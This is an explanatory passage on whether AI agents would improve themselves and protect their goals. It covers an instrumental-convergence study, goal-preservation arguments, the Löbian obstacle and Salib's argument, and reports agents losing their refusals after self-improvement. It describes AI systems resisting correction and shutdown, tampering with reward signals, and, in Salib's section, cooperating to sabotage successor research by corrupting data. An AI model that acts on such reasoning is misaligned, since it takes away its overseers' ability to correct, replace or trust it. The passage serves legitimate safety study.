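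In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether training makes a model's answers more instrumental. They gave 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The prompts cover a model evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' goals, and engaging in deception. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

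The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The table shows the share of instrumental answers at five points in this process.

| Point in training | Instrumental answers (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
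| After example answers | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| After comparisons | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| Final version | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

The early rise is hard to attribute to reinforcement learning because most of it came before that stage began, and the peak at step 200 is only six prompts above the level after the comparisons. The later fall is clearer. Between the version trained only on example answers and the final version, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started. In a larger model from the same family, the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

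Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning narrows the model's behaviour to the reasoning that solves the problems. Short episodes may be part of the explanation, because if the reward for a mathematics problem depends only on the answer, the model has no reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown for the sake of later problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about training on long tasks, where early preparation could help later.

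The percentages also depend heavily on which model scores the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for the same answers matched GPT-4o's 69% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time at step 200 and 88% for the final version. A limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may also have cut some reasoning short. If later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit could have lowered their scores for reasons unrelated to their goals.

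Role-play is another possible explanation. Of the 76 prompts, 41 use openly harmful language and 44 present people as obstacles. A model may take such a prompt as the beginning of a story about a dangerous machine and continue the story. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores. But their labels describe only the prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the model took a scenario as fiction.

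The test is also only indirect evidence about self-improvement. None of its six categories covers keeping a memory, learning or acquiring resources in general. The category on running copies of itself comes closest, since a copy can be a successor. Hacking could also give a system more resources. The scores measure what a model writes about a scenario, but improving its later decisions would require it to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation pooled information on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR.

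Experimenters could test this more directly by giving a model a series of related tasks and a place to write, without suggesting that it take notes. They could vary the number of tasks remaining and tell the model that number. If the model writes notes because they help with its goal, it should write more when 50 tasks remain than when two do, and none during the last task. If it takes notes just as often during the last task, it is probably following a habit from its training.

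## Would an agent trust its improved successor?

An agent that has found a way to improve still has to consider what its successor would do with the improvement. Suppose the lorry planner could build a program that loads twice as fast but cares only about filling each lorry, however many crates break. Building it would be worse for the planner's present goal than building nothing, because the program would also break crates faster.

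### Why an agent would guard its goal

Omohundro argues that a changed goal is dangerous to an agent because it affects everything the agent does afterwards, which is also why a lasting improvement is valuable. For example, an agent that loves books could start burning them after an error in its code or a suggestion from an arsonist. He therefore expects a capable system to state its goals clearly, so that later versions keep serving them.

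Bostrom limits the argument to final goals. The planner can drop the rule "glass last" whenever it finds a better one, but it has reason to keep its goal of getting crates to arrive intact. He considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for software. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy with the same goal carries on.

The agent doesn't need to be certain that a successor will keep its goal. Suppose the present agent produces 1 unit of what it wants, a faithful successor would produce *b*, and an unfaithful one would do *d* units of damage. If *p* is the probability that the successor is faithful, the agent gains from building it when

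pb − (1 − p)d > 1, so p > (1 + d) / (b + d).

If a faithful successor would produce 2 units and an unfaithful one would ignore the goal, *p* has to be above 50%. If an unfaithful one would do 8 units of damage, *p* has to be above 90%.

### When an agent might change its goal on purpose

Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions, one of which concerns commitment. A glassmaker may refuse to sign a contract with the planner for fear that it will abandon the job for better-paid work. If the planner made keeping its promises a final goal, and let the glassmaker verify this, it could get the contract. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent adopts a goal of retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when doing so leaves it worse off, and reveals this goal to deter attackers.

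An agent may also save resources by deleting part of its goal. Storing the planner's instructions about live animals might cost $1 a year, with a one in a thousand chance that they prevent a $200 loss that year. The instructions would then be worth only 20 cents a year, so the planner should delete them. Omohundro thinks such cases are unlikely to matter much.

An agent can have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to be motivated by compassion. Other people may also have preferences about what the agent wants, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. Bostrom points out that people sometimes knowingly accept a change in their values. Someone who isn't especially fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake later.

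### Three ways to value a changed future

The argument for guarding a goal assumes that the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if the agent doesn't. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of any utility function or policy for the next step.

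One example is a chess program that earns a reward for winning. A bug in its text interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of its future.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts its future actions as if its policy would never change. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that a changed successor will act differently.

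Suppose the lorry planner could make the same change. It now scores 0.6 a day on a scale from 0 to 1, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. After the change, it would load today's lorry as usual but load later ones so carelessly that it scored only 0.1 a day by its old standard. The table shows how the three agents would value the two choices.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
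|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

Only the realistic agent refuses the change. The hedonistic agent makes it, and in the worst case then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the agent's original utility function, in every situation the agent reaches. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The newer theorem is stronger because it covers all optimal policies, including those that pick at random between equally good options.

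A goal that survives every change can be a problem for designers. If they made a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they meant the agent to learn its goal gradually, it may modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with evidence. The chess program would keep its goal of earning rewards, but could alter the chessboard program to report wins.

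A more basic limit for self-improvement is that the agent in the theorem already acts optimally, so it can replace its policy with an equally good one but never a better one. It also knows exactly what each modification will do. But a bounded agent wants a successor because it can't find the best action itself, so it can't work out everything the successor will do.

### Trusting a successor without predicting it

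The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew how it searched, which gave them good reason to believe it would try to win. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses this example to explain its title, which means reasoning about a thinking system, especially one much like oneself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do.

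In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares study how an agent could reliably decide whether to trust successors far more intelligent than itself. They model trust as mathematical proof. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but consider proof the best formal model available.

An agent needs very high confidence in each change to itself because it may make many of them. If it makes 1,000 changes, each with a 99.9% chance of preserving its goal, the chance that the goal survives them all is only about 37%. Ordinary tests can't establish even 99.9%. A successor that passed all 60 of its tests could still have a failure rate of nearly 5%.

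### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 that requiring proof creates its own difficulty. Suppose the planner takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe using a set of axioms and rules, T. It wants to build a successor that has a faster computer but uses the same T and the same requirement for proof.

The planner can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the planner must also conclude that those actions are safe, so it needs the principle "if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".

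T can't prove that principle in general. The logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T can already prove S. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. So the planner would have to find a proof for every action in advance, which means doing all of the successor's thinking for it.

The reason is a self-referring statement. Let S be any claim, and let L be the statement "if T proves L, then S".

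1. Suppose T proves L. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Together with L, this gives a proof of S. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
2. Now add the principle "if T proves S, then S". T can combine it with the result of step 1 to prove "if T proves L, then S", which is L itself.
3. T has now proved L, and it can also prove that it has done so. By L, it follows that S is true.

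These steps work for any S. If T included the principle for every claim, it could prove both that all the crates will arrive intact and that they will all break.

A stronger set of axioms can prove a weaker set sound, so the planner could approve a successor with slightly weaker axioms. But that successor would have to give its own successor even weaker ones. If the planner starts 100 levels up, the chain ends after 100 generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because every descending sequence of such levels ends after finitely many steps. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that the problem also affects a person who wants to prove an AI system's reasoning correct and an agent thinking about its own future decisions.

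The obstacle matters for agents that require proof, including a Gödel machine whose rewritten version will go on accepting proofs. Systems that rely on tests instead, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, avoid it.

### The procrastination paradox

Trusting a successor too much also causes problems. In a puzzle that Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is that someone presses a button, no matter when. Each day, the agent can press it or save a little effort by leaving it for the next day's successor.

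Suppose today's agent fully trusts its successor's proofs. It knows that the successor will act only on a proof that someone will eventually press the button, so it concludes that someone will and leaves the button alone. Every later agent reasons the same way about its own successor, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has a proof that someone will.

Under compounding, an agent postponed its work forever because each delay would have increased its eventual output. Here, waiting does nothing for the goal. The fault is circular trust, in which each agent relies on its successor to press the button. A known deadline prevents this because the last agent has no successor and must press the button itself.

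### Partial remedies

Researchers call agents that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because each generation fits against the next like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which each agent can approve its successor without the axioms weakening below a fixed level.

One uses an endless sequence of theories. An agent using theory number *n* trusts the next theory if *n* doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as standard set theory. The sequence stays consistent because the agent can check this condition for any particular number but can't prove it for all numbers at once. The drawback is that the agent's axioms imply that set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

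The other construction adds an unknown number *k* to the agent's axioms. If a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps, as long as *k* is above zero. Someone outside the system can see that *k* could be as large as they like, but the agent never learns the value of *k*. It isn't clear what believing such an axiom would mean for a real agent.

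Researchers have since tried using probabilities instead of proofs. Logical induction, introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that have not yet been proved or refuted. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* calls it a partial response and finds no fully satisfactory solution as of 2026. A newer theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport gives conditions under which an agent sees no gain in modifying itself, but it assumes that the agent knows exactly which choices will look best to it later. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an error in this knowledge adds an equal error to the result, so the agent's errors must shrink towards zero as it learns.

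An agent can also rely on a checker outside itself. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof, so that people can still establish properties of the system as it changes. A program called *climber* applies a similar idea to axioms. In the full design, a language model proposes new axioms, and a fixed checker accepts only those with a certificate of soundness from a separate logical system. The program's logical strength can then grow, but the assurance that each new axiom is sound comes from a system the program doesn't control. This approach suits a planner that works under an engineer better than one that has nobody to rely on.

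### Salib's argument that AI will not want to improve itself

Salib argues that an AI system considering whether to create a more capable successor faces the same risk as people considering whether to create a more capable AI. The new system might want different things from its creator and be better at getting them.

An AI could give its successor an exact copy of the objective that trained it, which seems to be an advantage over people, but Salib gives two reasons why this may fail. First, if the objective rewards a system only for the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same objective would compete with the original AI for steel. Second, training may not have taught the original AI to care about its objective at all. An AI rewarded for bending wire into paperclips might have come to value bending. If its successor found that casting paperclips was faster and came to value casting,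 the successor would be better by the training objective but useless to the AI that built it.

Researchers have observed this kind of error, known as goal misgeneralisation. In an experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned a reward for each chest it opened and needed one key per chest. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys it could before opening the last chest.

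The three abilities on which Salib's argument depends (improving itself, seeing the risk and aligning a successor) can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves as far as it can without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
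| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects an AI to see the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align a successor last. To see the risk, it only needs to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because most ways of building a capable system don't produce an aligned one. Human abilities give some support for this order, since most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment.

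Salib therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems get to decide. They would wait to improve themselves until they had solved alignment, which would give people a chance to solve it first. If alignment is easier than improvement, three of the orders in the table become more likely, including two of the dangerous ones. But he thinks people would then probably solve alignment soon too.

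Salib's paper also mentions an earlier economic model by Joshua Gans, in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In that model, an AI can improve itself only by creating a narrower system that specialises in gaining power, and it can't align that system with its own goal, so it does better not to create the system. Salib considers both assumptions open to dispute. If the stakes are high, the second supports the model's conclusion only if the AI is almost certain to lose control of the new system. Suppose an AI can make 100 paperclips by itself, or 10,000 with the resources the new system would gather, but ends up with none if it loses control of that system. It should build the system if it has more than a 1% chance of keeping control.

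### Does the argument hold?

AI systems don't decide alone whether to build their successors. Salib's argument dates from May 2024, when GPT-4 didn't seem very good at machine-learning research. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's figures, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, because people gave it that work. This shows that any reluctance AI systems have hasn't stopped progress, though it doesn't refute a prediction about what they would do if the choice were theirs.

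Salib accepts that people may build improved successors anyway. He suggests that AI systems could cooperate to prevent this, for instance by showing one another their code, and might sabotage research by corrupting data or adding bugs. They would have an extra motive, since people usually stop running a model once they have a better one.

That motive could also lead to the opposite result. Suppose the planner believes there is an 80% chance that engineers will soon replace it with a program that ignores its goal. Staying as it is would then be worth 0.2 units on average instead of 1. Suppose also that a successor it built would stay in use, produce 2 units if faithful and do no damage otherwise. The planner should then build the successor if the chance of faithfulness is above 10%. Without the threat of replacement, that chance would have to be above 50%.

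The order in which these abilities appear is also uncertain. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved themselves without any apparent understanding of what a successor with different goals might do. Salib excludes such cases because he is discussing deliberate research by an agent that understands its own goals. Even such an agent might be able to explain a risk and still not act on it. GPT-4 could explain why one AI should fear another, but that doesn't show it would turn down an upgrade.

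Goals may also be easier to carry over than Salib assumes. An agent that wants crates to arrive intact, whoever loads them, has no reason to see a copy as a rival. Even a successor with a slightly different goal can be an improvement for the original. If it is three times as able and spends half of its effort on what the original wanted, it achieves 50% more of that than the original would have. The planner could also test a new program on old loads before handing over the work, although a successor that recognised the test might behave differently afterwards.

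### Which routes put the goal at most risk?

Salib's reasons apply much more to some changes than to others. For example, thinking longer about one load creates no lasting successor, so it poses little risk to the goal.

Salib calls switching to faster hardware a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, because the program stays the same. He adds that an agent might have to build a chip factory, which people could notice and stop, though renting computers is much easier. He still sees some danger, because a simulated human brain running very fast would face such different opportunities that its priorities might drift from those of the person it copied.

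Exact copies start with the same goals, but they compete if each wants to do the work itself. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for its own actions. Large groups can also behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments sometimes do.

On this view, retraining, or training a new model from scratch, is the most dangerous route. The agent's real goals are spread across billions of parameters that nobody can fully interpret, so it can't simply write them into the successor.

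Salib doesn't discuss notes, tools or changes to a workflow. By his reasoning they should be fairly safe, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Experiments suggest, however, they can change an agent's behaviour a great deal.

### Agents whose behaviour changed

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents became less safe as they improved. One of the agents, SE-Agent, ran on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful software, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

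They also tested AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows. After 20 rounds on coding exercises, it had replaced a single attempt at each task with three attempts and a step that combined them. The table gives percentages of harmful requests. The last column shows the effect of adding a short instruction for SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and for AFlow's combining step to pay attention to safety.

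| Agent and outcome | Before improvement | After improvement | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| SE-Agent wrote the harmful software | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| AFlow's agent refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| AFlow's agent wrote the harmful software | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The combining step tended to choose the most detailed of the three answers. In one case it chose a program that really contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a false message saying it had.

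In another test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with the feedback the agent had received. Several models then acted against the interests of the customer or the business in more than 60% of cases, copying whatever had earned good ratings. One told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the records, none of the models behaved this way. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the test shows how easily memory can mislead a model, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

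An agent's behaviour can change suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's answers stayed about equally safe until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. This was a single run with ten test questions at each check.

Retraining had a more gradual effect. Models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Another agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself to use a computer, but did neither afterwards.

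These tests measure refusals and cautious behaviour, which developers trained into the models. An agent can lose those habits and still have the same final goal, if it has one. The tests also don't show whether an agent would reject such a change, because the agents had no choice. The agents most resemble Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, since nothing in the process predicted how an update would alter later behaviour.

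The results weaken the ranking based on Salib's argument. SE-Agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, even though its notes left its parameters unchanged. Notes are still easier to undo than retraining, because an agent or its developers can delete them. Extra safety training raised one retrained model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Tools bring a different danger, because an agent may adopt code that someone else wrote for another purpose. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused only 7.3% of the time. Even when the researchers told it to check each project for safety first, it refused only 69% of the time.
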